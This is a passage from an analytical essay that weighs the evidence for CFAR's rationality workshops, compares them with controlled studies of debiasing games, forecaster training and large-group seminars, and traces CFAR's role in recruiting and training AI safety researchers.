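Although CFAR had built its early classes on research into cognitive biases, Keys included only four bias tests in the study. One tested calibration, another anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), and a third framing, in which the form of a question changes people's choices. The fourth was a logic puzzle about three people.

In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is unmarried, and Anne's marital status is not given. Participants had to decide whether a married person was looking at an unmarried person.

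The answer is yes, though most people say it's impossible to tell. If she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The puzzle tests whether people work through both possibilities.

People do better on a puzzle like this the second time they see one, even without a workshop. Keys therefore gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This avoided the practice effect, but it meant comparing two different groups of about 60 people each, whereas the other measures compared the same group of about 130 people before and after.

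The participants showed no statistically significant bias on calibration, anchoring or framing, even when Keys combined both groups, so these tests could not have detected a reduction in those biases. On the puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% afterwards. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26. If the workshop did raise the success rate from 34% to 43%, a study of this size would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. CFAR would have needed roughly 450 people in each group for the usual 80% chance.

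The participants were also unusual to begin with. Overall, 39% solved the puzzle, compared with 14% in the 2002 psychology study from which Keys took it and 46% in LessWrong's 2012 census. A standard test may have been too easy to show progress in many of them. Keys said the accuracy of people's beliefs was not a focus of the study, although it is half of what CFAR means by rationality. After the failed interviews of 2012 and the weak tests of 2015, CFAR had no usable measure of that accuracy.

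### Whether people changed or only their answers did

Nearly all the improvements were self-reported. Keys pointed out that some of the scales have independent support; scores on the happiness scale, for example, agree to some extent with how happy people's friends think they are. He also argued that someone who tends to give flattering answers will do so both times, so the bias cancels out when he subtracts one score from the other. Participants might even have exaggerated more the first time, since they were describing themselves to the people about to teach them.

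This defence works less well where the workshop teaches people which answer is good. CFAR's instructors tell participants to anticipate obstacles and to treat emotions as useful information. A year later, participants answered survey questions about whether they anticipated obstacles and whether their emotions helped them. Keys saw the problem and put less weight on these answers, which gave the study its most impressive numbers. Emotions came second at 0.41, and planning for obstacles, taken separately, rose by 0.48. Conscientiousness is probably better evidence despite the smaller change, because the questions come from a general personality test and CFAR teaches to them less directly.

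Participants also had reasons to judge the workshop generously. They had given up several days and often paid thousands of dollars, and most were very pleased they had. In one early survey, CFAR asked 20 randomly chosen alumni to rate from 0 to 10 how glad they were to have come. Eighteen replied, with an average of 9.6. People who feel that way about a course will naturally look for signs that it worked. Keys noted that a control group of people who stayed at home wouldn't correct for this bias, since they would have no workshop to feel loyal to.

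### People who never answered the second survey

Sixty-one people completed the first survey but not the second. If they had benefited less than the others, the published averages are too high. Keys suggested a pessimistic correction in which these people didn't change at all. For conscientiousness, the average change across all 196 people would then be:

(135 × 0.24 + 61 × 0) ÷ 196 ≈ 0.17

The same correction reduces the gain for project habits from 0.45 to 0.31, for emotions from 0.41 to 0.28 and for happiness from 0.19 to 0.13. Some of the missing people may have got worse, so the true gains could be smaller still. But to cancel the gain in conscientiousness, they would have had to decline by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, which is hard to believe because it is more than twice as much as the others improved.

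Keys thought even the correction was too harsh. He reasoned that people who never answer probably resemble those who answer late, after several reminders. So he combined the measures that had improved into one score and compared early and late responders. The average improvement on this score, which uses different units from the table, was 0.54. The first tenth to respond had improved by 1.29, while the rest averaged about 0.43, with only a slight decline towards the end. Extending that trend to the people who never answered gave an estimate of 0.51 for the whole group.

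He also followed up with non-respondents from the January and April 2015 workshops, which raised the response rate from 77% to 88%. The average improvement for those workshops was again 0.54. This second check is weaker than it sounds, because only 48 people attended those workshops and the extra effort brought in about five of them. If the keenest people answer first, the most disappointed may never answer, and a line drawn through the late responders would miss them. Drop-out probably inflated the results somewhat, but it can't explain most of them.

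### Improvement that would have come anyway

A group of ambitious people in their twenties might well be doing better a year later without any workshop. The rise in romantic satisfaction, for instance, came almost entirely from the share of participants with a partner growing from 58% to 67%. Single people remained about as dissatisfied as before, and couples about as content. Some participants may have found a partner thanks to CFAR, but people of that age also find partners on their own.

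Keys tested this explanation in three ways. First, he looked at published research, which found that the average person's happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion don't rise during their twenties. Conscientiousness does, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, an eighth of the change he found. Next, he checked whether older participants had started with higher scores, as they should have if this kind of person steadily improves with age. Overall they hadn't, though conscientiousness, self-efficacy and the quality of working hours were each about 0.03 higher per year of age. Finally, he compared participants by the time between their two surveys. If people were improving steadily for other reasons, those with a fifteen-month gap should have gained much more than those with a six-month gap, but they gained no more.

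These checks make slow, steady growth an unlikely explanation, but they do much less to rule out a sudden burst of effort. Someone who has just decided to improve their life may book a workshop, change jobs and start exercising in the same few months. Most of their progress would come early and then level off, and even the shortest gap in the study was more than six months. Neither the population averages nor the comparison by age would reveal this, because most people in their twenties haven't just made such a decision.

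Without a control group, CFAR's numbers also can't be compared directly with results from placebo-controlled trials. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, the Australian guest found the 0.36 rise in work satisfaction impressive compared with an effect of about 0.3 for antidepressants. But the antidepressant figure is how much more patients improve on the drug than on a placebo, while CFAR's is the whole improvement over a year, including anything that would have happened without the workshop. The guest agreed that the comparison was flawed after a commenter pointed this out.

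### Signing up at a low point

People often look for help when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad periods tend to end. Someone whose job has been miserable for two months is more likely to book a workshop than a contented colleague, and is also likely to feel better about work a year later even without attending. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If people instead signed up when they felt especially hopeful, the same effect would lead the study to underestimate the benefits.

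Keys noted that many participants book months in advance, which gives them time to return to normal before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff whether participants tend to arrive at a low or a high point, without telling them why he wanted to know. On a scale from −10 (low) to +10 (high), five staff members answered +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2, an average of +0.4. All five stressed that they were guessing.

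This is the weakest of his checks. The staff couldn't agree on the direction, and they mostly knew participants from the workshops, so they had little idea what those people were normally like. The results also give some reason for suspicion, because the biggest improvements in well-being were in work satisfaction and feeling stuck, as one would expect if people came because they were stuck at work. CFAR could have tested this easily by asking people the same questions when they applied and again just before the workshop. The workshop couldn't have caused any rise in scores between those two points.

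The 2012 trial was small, but it is valuable here because random admission should leave about as many people at a low point, or determined to change their lives, in the control group as in the workshop. The two traits that improved in that trial, self-efficacy and emotional stability, improved again in 2015, and Keys had singled them out beforehand as things to check. However, they rose by only 0.16 and 0.13, among the smallest significant changes in the 2015 study, so the two studies together support a small benefit better than the larger numbers.

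### What critics asked for

Several readers thought Keys could have included a control group without randomising. One suggested surveying people who had wanted to attend but had a scheduling clash. Keys replied that there were too few of them, and that CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong's readers, its newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants but had decided against it for this study. Any of these three groups would have helped to show how much similar people change in a year, though rejected applicants presumably differ from accepted ones in ways that matter to CFAR.

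The same critic thought the study was good only for suggesting hypotheses, because it resembled two separate snapshots of a population. That is too severe, because Keys compared each person with their own earlier answers, so differences between the people in the two surveys can't explain the results. Other readers wanted the raw data. CFAR had promised its participants privacy, so Keys planned to share the data only with a few statisticians who would agree to protect it.

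### The friends' surveys and later data

Keys's best answer to doubts about self-report was to ask participants' friends. CFAR had sent friends surveys in the 2012 trial and did so again for the workshops in October and November 2013. It then rewrote the questions and treated those two workshops as a pilot. For the 2015 study, it asked two friends of each participant to describe them before the workshop and again about a year later. Friends can be biased too, particularly if they have heard praise for the workshop, but they haven't paid for it or been taught which habits CFAR approves of.

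When Keys published the main study, he said CFAR had almost finished collecting the friends' answers and would report them after the analysis, which he expected to start in about a week. The results don't seem to have come out, which is a serious gap because they could have shown whether anyone else could see the improvements. CFAR was also following up participants from the June and November 2015 workshops and planned to publish updated figures, but these don't seem to have appeared either.

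CFAR then gave more public attention to what its alumni went on to do. CFAR (2017) used a survey of all its alumni and interviews with some who seemed to be doing especially important work. That report omitted the earlier measures, which led an outsider to ask in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* why CFAR didn't track personality traits or scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. As one commenter explained, Raven's would be an odd choice because it measures a kind of intelligence that training has hardly ever improved, so a person could become much better at running their life and still get the same score.

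Keys replied that CFAR had kept collecting the measures from 2015 and that he was analysing a couple of years of data. That analysis also seems to be unpublished. He regarded the established scales mainly as a check that the workshop was having some effect. They were little help in improving it, because the results took months to arrive and were too noisy to compare one workshop with the next. They also covered the whole workshop, so an instructor who had rewritten the class on trigger-action plans couldn't tell whether the new version was better. Greater conscientiousness was also only loosely related to what the staff were trying to teach.

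These are good reasons for instructors to want other feedback as well. But someone deciding whether to spend $4,000 and five days on a workshop needs to know whether it works as a whole, and a slow, broad measure is suitable for that.

CFAR has published even less about its more recent workshops. In *Help Needed*, someone planning a follow-up survey of the 2022 Prague workshops asked readers to help with the questions and hoped to share the results if time allowed, but none seem to have been published. In *2022 Czech Workshops*, Kingsley (2025) described those workshops as successful, and CFAR said the November 2025 pilot "went quite well".

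Since the restart, CFAR has relied on exit surveys, in which participants rate the activities and answer open questions. One question in November 2025 was "who were you, when you were here?", which the staff asked to learn what the workshop had brought out in people. The surveys can help instructors decide which classes to keep, but they don't measure whether anyone still uses a technique six months later. Participants also fill them in at the end of several days among new friends, when they are probably at their most enthusiastic.

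This partly reflects a change in what CFAR is trying to do. Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that having as much data as possible behind its methods isn't one of CFAR's principles. She says CFAR likes data but hasn't verified most of its material in randomised trials, and also believes in acting on intuition. A commenter on *More details on CFAR's new workshops* who wondered why CFAR didn't run clearly measurable experiments was told that it is trying to create a particular social setting, which includes some individual training. If so, personality tests may miss part of what the staff value. But a setting that helps people think should still have some effect on them after they go home, which researchers could look for.

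### A trial that could settle the question

The simplest good design is a randomised waiting list. CFAR would accept applicants as usual, then draw lots to decide who attends the next workshop and who waits a year. Everyone would answer the same questions on applying, just before the first group's workshop, and six and twelve months after it. Those on the waiting list would attend after the last survey. Both groups would contain similar people at similar points in their lives, so comparing them would account for ordinary growth and regression to the mean.

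The trial would also need friends' ratings and tests of actual performance, so that it does not rely on self-report. To test calibration, people could answer a hundred factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The reasoning problems should be hard enough that most applicants fail them at first, and each round of testing should use a different version. An outside researcher should publish the list of outcomes and the planned analysis before the first workshop, then publish the results whatever they are.

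The number of people depends on the size of the effect (d) and on how closely people's earlier scores predict their later ones (the correlation, r). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly:

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

The 2015 results imply a correlation of about 0.8 for conscientiousness, which greatly reduces the number of people the trial would need. Detecting an effect of 0.24 would require about 98 people in each group, and detecting the more cautious 0.17 would require about 196. If 31% dropped out, as in 2015, CFAR would have to recruit about 570 people in total to detect the smaller effect. Giving them all a place would take 23 workshops of 25 guests each.

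CFAR could once have run such a trial in a few years. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists nine main workshops in 2014. At the four a year that Salamon hoped for in 2026, the trial would take almost six years, and longer if some applicants refused to have their places assigned at random. If each workshop lost as much as the one in November 2025, the total loss would be about $650,000, though the same workshops would lose that much without a trial. Paying each participant and two friends $50 for each of three surveys, with the survey on applying left unpaid, would add about $256,000, before the researcher's salary. Those payments alone would exceed the $200,000 in donations CFAR was seeking for all of 2026.

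Even this trial would show only whether the whole workshop helps. To test the techniques themselves, CFAR would also have to offer some applicants an equally long and friendly retreat without the classes. The Australian guest proposed a similar comparison, between CFAR's participants and people who go to other rationalist gatherings. Since a workshop makes a profit when 25 guests pay the full price of about $5,000, a free retreat of the same size should cost less than $125,000. But if half the benefit of a workshop came from being around the other people there, the classes would have only half the effect of the whole workshop, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

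CFAR could learn something much sooner from data it has already collected. The friends' surveys from 2014 and 2015 cover the same participants as Keys's study, and the 2012 trial has a randomised control group. At least one member of that group had still not attended a workshop years later and offered to answer more questions.

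## Controlled studies of comparable training

CFAR's small trial and its survey without a control group leave it unclear how much a workshop helps. Researchers have tested other short courses more thoroughly, and their results give some idea of what to expect. Most of these courses train a narrow, measurable skill, such as forecasting. A few are personal growth seminars with aims about as broad as CFAR's.

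### Games and videos about bias

For decades, training in good judgement mostly failed to transfer to problems unlike the ones people had practised. Weather forecasters, for example, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Long courses did better. People who study statistics at university, for instance, do use it on everyday problems. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single session could be enough. A US agency that funds intelligence research paid for the work and chose six biases that affect analysts.

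The researchers randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh to watch a half-hour video or play a detective game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and gave advice on avoiding them, such as considering alternative explanations. Players also faced situations designed to elicit the biases as they searched for a missing neighbour. They were told how biased their decisions had been and answered practice questions with immediate feedback. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the session and 196 took another test eight weeks later. In the second, which used a new game and video about three other biases, 238 completed the session and 192 took the later test after twelve weeks.

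Bias scores fell by 46% after the first game and 32% after the second. At the later tests, scores were still 35% and 24% below where they started. The videos reduced bias by 19% and 26% at first, and by 20% and 19% at the later tests. The table gives the reduction in each bias as an effect size.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, 8 or 12 weeks | Video, same day | Video, 8 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
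| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error (blaming character for what circumstances explain) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming that others think as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
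| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance to a typical case) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These numbers would be smaller on the scale Keys used for CFAR's participants. Judging by the results that can be checked, Morewedge and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of people's changes, whereas Keys divided it by the spread of their scores. If people's scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8, an effect of 1.0 in this table would be about 0.63 on Keys's scale.

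The experiments also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before. But random assignment makes the comparison between the game and the video trustworthy, and that comparison is more useful for CFAR. Immediately after the session, people who had watched the video were better at identifying biases by name, but people who had played the game were less biased. Knowing about a bias evidently isn't enough to avoid it. Practice and feedback probably explain the game's advantage, though the game also took about twice as long as the video.

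The first game taught players to avoid confirmation bias in three kinds of problem, and the researchers also tested them on three kinds it hadn't taught. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the untaught kinds as on the taught ones. This result shows transfer only between kinds of test question, and the players knew they were taking a test.

### Transfer to a business decision

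The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that training helps people correct their biases when something prompts them, but that real decisions seldom come with a prompt. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this on graduate business students at HEC Paris. The school offered them the first detective game as free training, in sessions spread over 20 days. One of their ordinary courses included a case in which they had to decide whether a motor-racing team with engine trouble should enter a race. Some students played the game before the case and others after it, and nobody told them that the two were connected.

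The case is modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Racing looks like the right choice at first. One chart shows the temperatures at which the team's engines have failed, and another shows the temperatures at which they haven't. Only students who compare the two can see that an engine will almost certainly fail in the cold on race day.

Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The text of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this as a 29% reduction, but the journal society's abstract gives 19%, which is what the two percentages imply. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anything from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

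The students chose their own training dates, so the better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only the 50 students who trained within a day before or after doing the case. Of these, 50% of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 86% of those who trained after it. The effect also remained after the researchers adjusted for grades and test scores. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, though 50 students is a very small sample and the analysis wasn't registered in advance.

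A harder problem is that the right answer was to withdraw, so training that merely made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, and they gave fewer arguments for racing but not significantly more against it. The researchers found that lower confidence didn't account for the effect, but adding a second case, in which the right answer was to race, would have made a much better test. It would also have shown whether people who learn to resist one bias overcorrect, which is a risk for CFAR's students too.

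The study provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts. Among students who had trained six or seven weeks before the case, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days and 72% of untrained students. The earlier-trained group had only 57 students, so its differences from the other two groups could easily be due to chance.

Most of the business students got the case wrong even though they did well on a short reasoning test, and neither that test nor their grades predicted who would get it right. People who do well on puzzles can evidently still have plenty to learn about decisions. The same may be true of CFAR's unusually clever participants, who showed no measurable anchoring or framing bias in the 2015 survey.

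In *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (2024), the same three researchers still described their findings as limited to a single field experiment and called for replications in other areas. They also couldn't say why the game had transferred better than earlier training. It might have been more engaging, provided more practice and feedback, or combined general principles with a wider range of problems. On this evidence, a short course can reduce bias on tests for two or three months, and it has probably improved one realistic decision. No one knows whether it improves the decisions people make over the following years.

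### An hour of training for forecasters

The best evidence that training can make beliefs more accurate comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to a training group or a control group. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date, and the project scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known.

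The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events, ask how often the outcome had occurred in them, and then adjust that figure for new evidence. The course also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened scores:

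B = 2 × (1 − p)²

A forecaster who was 90% sure of the right answer scores 0.02, one who was 70% sure scores 0.18, and one who was 50% sure scores 0.5. A forecaster who was 90% sure of the wrong answer scores 1.62, a heavy penalty for misplaced confidence.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training improved these scores by 6 to 11% relative to the control group. Each year's comparison covered about 210 to 400 forecasters. The advantage was roughly 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two. Trained forecasters kept their lead throughout each nine-month season, although they spent no more time on the task than the control group.

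This result is stronger than the racing case because it comes from random assignment and hundreds of questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. However, the analysis left out people who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so it shows the effect of training only on those who kept answering. These people also practised for months, and every new question was a cue to use what they had learned. A CFAR participant deciding whether to change jobs gets no such cue and may not learn for years whether the decision was right.

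In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Their forecasts were more accurate when they mentioned comparison classes. This is only a correlation, but it supports asking older students how long their thesis chapters took instead of relying on one's own sense of surprise.

Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years and found that working in teams also improved accuracy, as did grouping the best forecasters together. This gives some indirect support to Salamon's belief that friendship and rationality training belong together, at least for people who work on the same questions and can see their scores.

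CFAR could have used this method instead of its failed 2012 interviews, by asking participants and a control group to forecast the same fifty public events and comparing their Brier scores. This would have tested only one part of forming true beliefs, but one that CFAR's founders cared about.

### The Forum and other seminars

The Forum, a seminar from the company of est founder Werner Erhard, is the closest match to a CFAR workshop in format. Fisher, Silver and colleagues write in *Evaluating a Large Group Awareness Training* (1990) that such seminars cover personal effectiveness, decision-making, responsibility and commitment, and then encourage people to apply their insights to their lives. They typically last several days and can have hundreds of participants.

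Fisher and colleagues followed 83 people who took the Forum in a large north-eastern US city in 1985, along with 52 similar people who didn't. Everyone answered questions on subjects such as self-esteem, health, social life and life satisfaction, first four to six weeks before the seminar, then four to six weeks after it, and again after 18 months. The researchers said they were studying the quality of life in North America, which gave participants less reason to praise the Forum in their answers, whereas CFAR's participants knew their survey was about CFAR's workshop.

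Soon after the seminar, participants felt slightly more in control of their lives than the comparison group did. After 18 months this difference had disappeared, and no others had emerged. The finding is more credible because Erhard's company paid for the research but agreed to leave the methods to the researchers. It is also a reason for caution about the gain in self-efficacy, one of the two traits that improved in CFAR's 2012 trial. Self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve one's problems, is similar to a sense of control, and that trial lasted only about a year.

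But the study couldn't have ruled out small benefits. With groups of 83 and 52, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. If they adjust for earlier scores that correlate with later ones at 0.8, as conscientiousness did in CFAR's survey, they can detect a difference of about 0.3. Most of the changes in well-being and personality that Keys reported were smaller than that. The Forum's participants also weren't randomly assigned, though the comparison group should have shown how much similar people change without attending.

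Prison officials and researchers ran a randomised trial of est at a federal prison. Of the 313 inmates who volunteered, 150 were chosen at random to take the course. The rest went on a waiting list and received scholarships to use after their release. This is nearly the design CFAR would need. ICSA's *Large Group Awareness Trainings*, a review from an association that studies cults, ranks the trial among the best for its methods. It concludes that no research in the field convincingly shows a positive effect on behaviour. Such an association may be inclined to scepticism, but the Forum study supports the same conclusion.

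Research on residential health retreats has reported much more positive results. In *The health impact of residential retreats*, a systematic review, every study reported a significant improvement in at least one outcome after the retreat. The outcomes included well-being, stress and blood pressure. Some of these benefits may well be real, but one improvement among many outcomes is weak evidence. People may also feel better after several days away from work, whatever they do there, which could account for some of the improvement in CFAR's survey.

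There is less evidence on harm. *Effects of large group awareness training on participants' psychiatric status* (1987) reported a few stress reactions and no psychiatric casualties among more than 300 participants in such seminars who were given psychiatric interviews. Serious harm therefore looks uncommon, but with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred.

### How far the comparison reaches

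A typical CFAR class lasts an hour, about as long as the detective game or the forecasters' training, so its length is no reason to expect it to fail. Students also practice in pairs, which makes the classes more like the game than the video. The game's other advantage was immediate feedback on mistakes, which CFAR usually can't offer. When the student tries murphyjitsu on her thesis plan, her partner can point out a step she has skipped, but she won't know whether she foresaw the right obstacle until the deadline. In goal factoring, nobody can mark her answers, because there is no independent list of her goals to check them against.

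A lower score for confirmation bias doesn't show that someone will choose a better career or enjoy their work more, and researchers haven't followed the people in these experiments long enough to find out. Researchers did measure broad changes after the Forum, but found none that lasted. That should lower expectations for CFAR, though not to zero. A questionnaire about self-esteem and life satisfaction would probably not detect that someone had used one technique to stop putting off their tax return. CFAR teaches many such techniques, while the Forum focused more on general insights.

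CFAR also teaches a possible answer to Kahneman's objection, made in a 2018 interview, that "the world doesn't provide cues". People can create their own cues with a trigger-action plan. A manager could decide, "When I catch myself listing reasons for a plan I already like, I will look for one fact that would sink it." If-then plans help people pursue ordinary goals, so they might also help people remember to check for bias. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving all participants the detective game, having a random half write such a plan, and giving everyone an unannounced case two months later.

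## Recruiting and preparing AI safety researchers

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon writes that a large majority of donations to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety groups, or because they expected it to help in some other way. Until the end of 2016, however, CFAR described its mission as cause-neutral, meaning that it taught people to think better without committing to any one cause.

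### The motive for founding CFAR

When Salamon took up AI risk in 2008, by her estimate about twenty people were working on it, together putting in the hours of roughly five full-time jobs. She felt isolated from almost everyone else because the danger didn't seem to register with them. Jennifer Kahn reported in *The New York Times* in January 2016 that Yudkowsky, too, had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. According to Kahn's account, quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to overcome the problem.

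Salamon gave a slightly different account in 2025, saying she worked on CFAR to provide a community in which people working on AI risk would feel less alienated. In her account the training was for people who already understood the danger, rather than for those who didn't yet, as Kahn describes. A workshop could easily serve both groups, and AI is the reason for it in both accounts. Both date from years after the event, but the title of the first camp, in 2011, supports them because it included existential risk.

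Not all of the staff shared this motive. Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year around 2013, recalls that some colleagues had taken the job because they thought it was the best thing they could do about existential risk. She hadn't, so she says the issue influenced her thinking about the classes and the choice of guests much less. When people asked what she did, she told them she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

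### What CFAR told the public before 2016

By 2012 the camps' title no longer mentioned existential risk, and journalists later wrote about CFAR mostly as self-improvement. Kahn's article was headlined "The Happiness Code", and *Vice* reported in May 2016 that CFAR taught people to think more like computers. But Kahn also explained the connection with AI, eleven months before CFAR changed its mission.

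CFAR was more specific when it spoke to effective altruists. At one of their gatherings in 2014, its staff argued roughly that the world's big problems need capable, rational and altruistic people. CFAR could teach only a few people, they said, but people pick up habits from those around them. It therefore looked for participants who already had some of these qualities and brought them together in the hope that they would acquire the others. The plan was openly meant to shape people who would work on the world's problems, though the staff didn't say which problems. Someone who had heard the plan saw CFAR's 2016 mission as a refinement of the same idea.

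By the summer of 2015, CFAR was also running or planning programmes for people who might work on AI. It announced them publicly, so it would be too strong to say that it hid its interest in AI. But someone who read only about the ordinary workshops could have attended one without knowing that many donors hoped some participants would end up at MIRI.

### Programmes for future AI researchers

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program offered the most direct path to a job. Salamon advertised it on LessWrong in April 2015, and CFAR ran it for MIRI from 7 to 26 July. The program lasted nearly three weeks, more than four times as long as a mainline workshop. This gave MIRI plenty of time to get to know people it might hire, and it hired some of them.

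That same month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, included CFAR in its first round of AI safety grants. It recommended $111,757 for a specialised workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", or about $2,480 per student, well below the $3,900 that CFAR charged ordinary guests. The students had already chosen to study AI, so the workshop was a chance to influence how they thought about its risks before they became senior researchers.

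Rice and Naik wonder whether FLI's grant paid for the summer fellows. It probably didn't, because FLI paid it on 1 September, five weeks after the fellows had gone home. The grant more likely paid for one of two workshops, "CFAR for ML Researchers" (ML stands for machine learning) or the "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy". In the discussion of *CFAR's new mission statement*, where CFAR invited comments in December 2016, a reader asked what had come of both workshops.

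In February 2018, CFAR and MIRI began a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), holding eight that year and many more in 2019. MIRI described the material as a mixture of rationality teaching "loosely similar" to CFAR's and content about AI risk, including forecasting, different people's views of where the technical problems lay, and possible research directions.

A computer scientist could come to AIRCS with little idea of what AI safety research involved and leave with several possible projects. The programme also exposed guests to disagreement within the field, which is better than teaching them one approach. However, people who disagree about how to reduce a risk usually agree that it is serious, so guests could hear several views without hearing from anyone who thinks the whole field is mistaken.

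### Camps for gifted teenagers

CFAR's connection with future researchers could begin in high school, through the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). The camp began in 2012 and soon grew from eight days to about two weeks. In *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains its support for the camp and says that students typically show exceptional ability in mathematics. Many had scored highly among US entrants in national or international competitions.

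SPARC had no full-time staff in 2016, and of the five key people, only Salamon was paid for the work. The others included Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI at Stanford; and Andrew Critch, by then a research fellow at MIRI. For two weeks, the students lived alongside adults who were as mathematically gifted as they were and had chosen to work on AI or something close to it. Critch had the kind of job that some of SPARC's supporters had in mind for the students.

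FLI gave SPARC a three-year grant in 2015, worth about $30,000 in each of the last two years. The project summary, which Open Philanthropy quotes, is the plainest statement of the recruiting aim in any of these programmes. It proposes a camp for "extraordinarily gifted high school students", such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The camp would emphasise AI, correcting cognitive biases, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would be about AI and related technical subjects, and two would focus on AI's effects on society. The reasoning was that AI is more likely to turn out well if the next generation of researchers is thoughtful and cares about safety.

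Open Philanthropy awarded SPARC $304,000 over two years in May 2016. It was especially interested in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism and of the risks of advanced AI. A 16-year-old at the camp would probably need nearly a decade of study before doing independent research, so this was a much slower way to find researchers than the fellows programme.

Students may have heard less about this aim than the funders did. In April 2012, Art of Problem Solving, a website for young mathematicians, announced the first camp as a "New Free Summer Camp On Math and Rationality". That was three years before FLI's grant, and the camp may have changed or told later applicants more. If students weren't told of the aim, that matters more than it would at an adult workshop, because teenagers are probably less likely to ask why an adult they admire is recommending a career.

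In May 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave CFAR $340,000 for the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). CFAR made ESPR a separate organisation in 2019, under Jan Kulveit. SPARC continued to receive money through CFAR, including a $700,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022, when CFAR's public workshops had almost stopped.

### The argument of December 2016

CFAR gave up cause neutrality in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a LessWrong post that Salamon published on 3 December 2016. The post said that CFAR's staff cared a lot about AI safety in particular, and about otherwise improving the odds that "humanity reaches the stars". It argued that "our collective epistemology", meaning how well people form beliefs together, limited this work more than a shortage of supporters did.

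CFAR was wary of any "spreadable viewpoint" that people pass on without the reasoning behind it. For example, a student might hear from friends that advanced AI may be dangerous, find them convincing and start repeating it. But if she can't reconstruct the argument, she can't tell which research would reduce the danger, and she won't notice if new evidence undermines one of the steps. Ten thousand supporters like her would make AI safety more popular but wouldn't do much to solve its problems.

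CFAR therefore intended to improve individual thinking and the habits that let people think together, and to do so among the fairly small groups working on existential risk. It named three kinds of people it wanted to reach:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better
- students and others in effective altruism who were deciding how to do the most good with their careers
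- "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works, even in subjects as confusing as AI safety

The announcement's slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". CFAR wanted to make people's beliefs more accurate, as measured by Brier scores, rather than spread a message to more people. Mathematically minded readers pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so "boosting" was the wrong word. Several suggested other names, including "accuracy-boosting".

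The argument is plausible because researchers can't easily test ideas about machines that don't exist yet, so they may hold a bad theory for years, whereas a chemist with a bad theory soon gets bad results. It is hard to know whether the field was shorter of people or of good thinking. In 2008, when Salamon could count about twenty people in the field, numbers were surely a large part of the problem, and she didn't say how many people it would need before the quality of their thinking mattered more. CFAR worked on both problems. Its summer fellows learned to think about AI safety, and some of them joined MIRI's staff.

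A few days later, CFAR posted a longer mission statement on its website, promising "high-quality training to a small number of people" whom the staff thought unusually well placed to help the world. One reader asked for evidence that these people were better placed than others in rich countries with the same IQ. Another said the statement's heavy jargon, such as "original seeing" and "know the right passwords", would put off some of the people CFAR wanted to attract. A third thought it read more like Salamon's reflections on CFAR's identity than a mission statement.

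### The case for staying neutral

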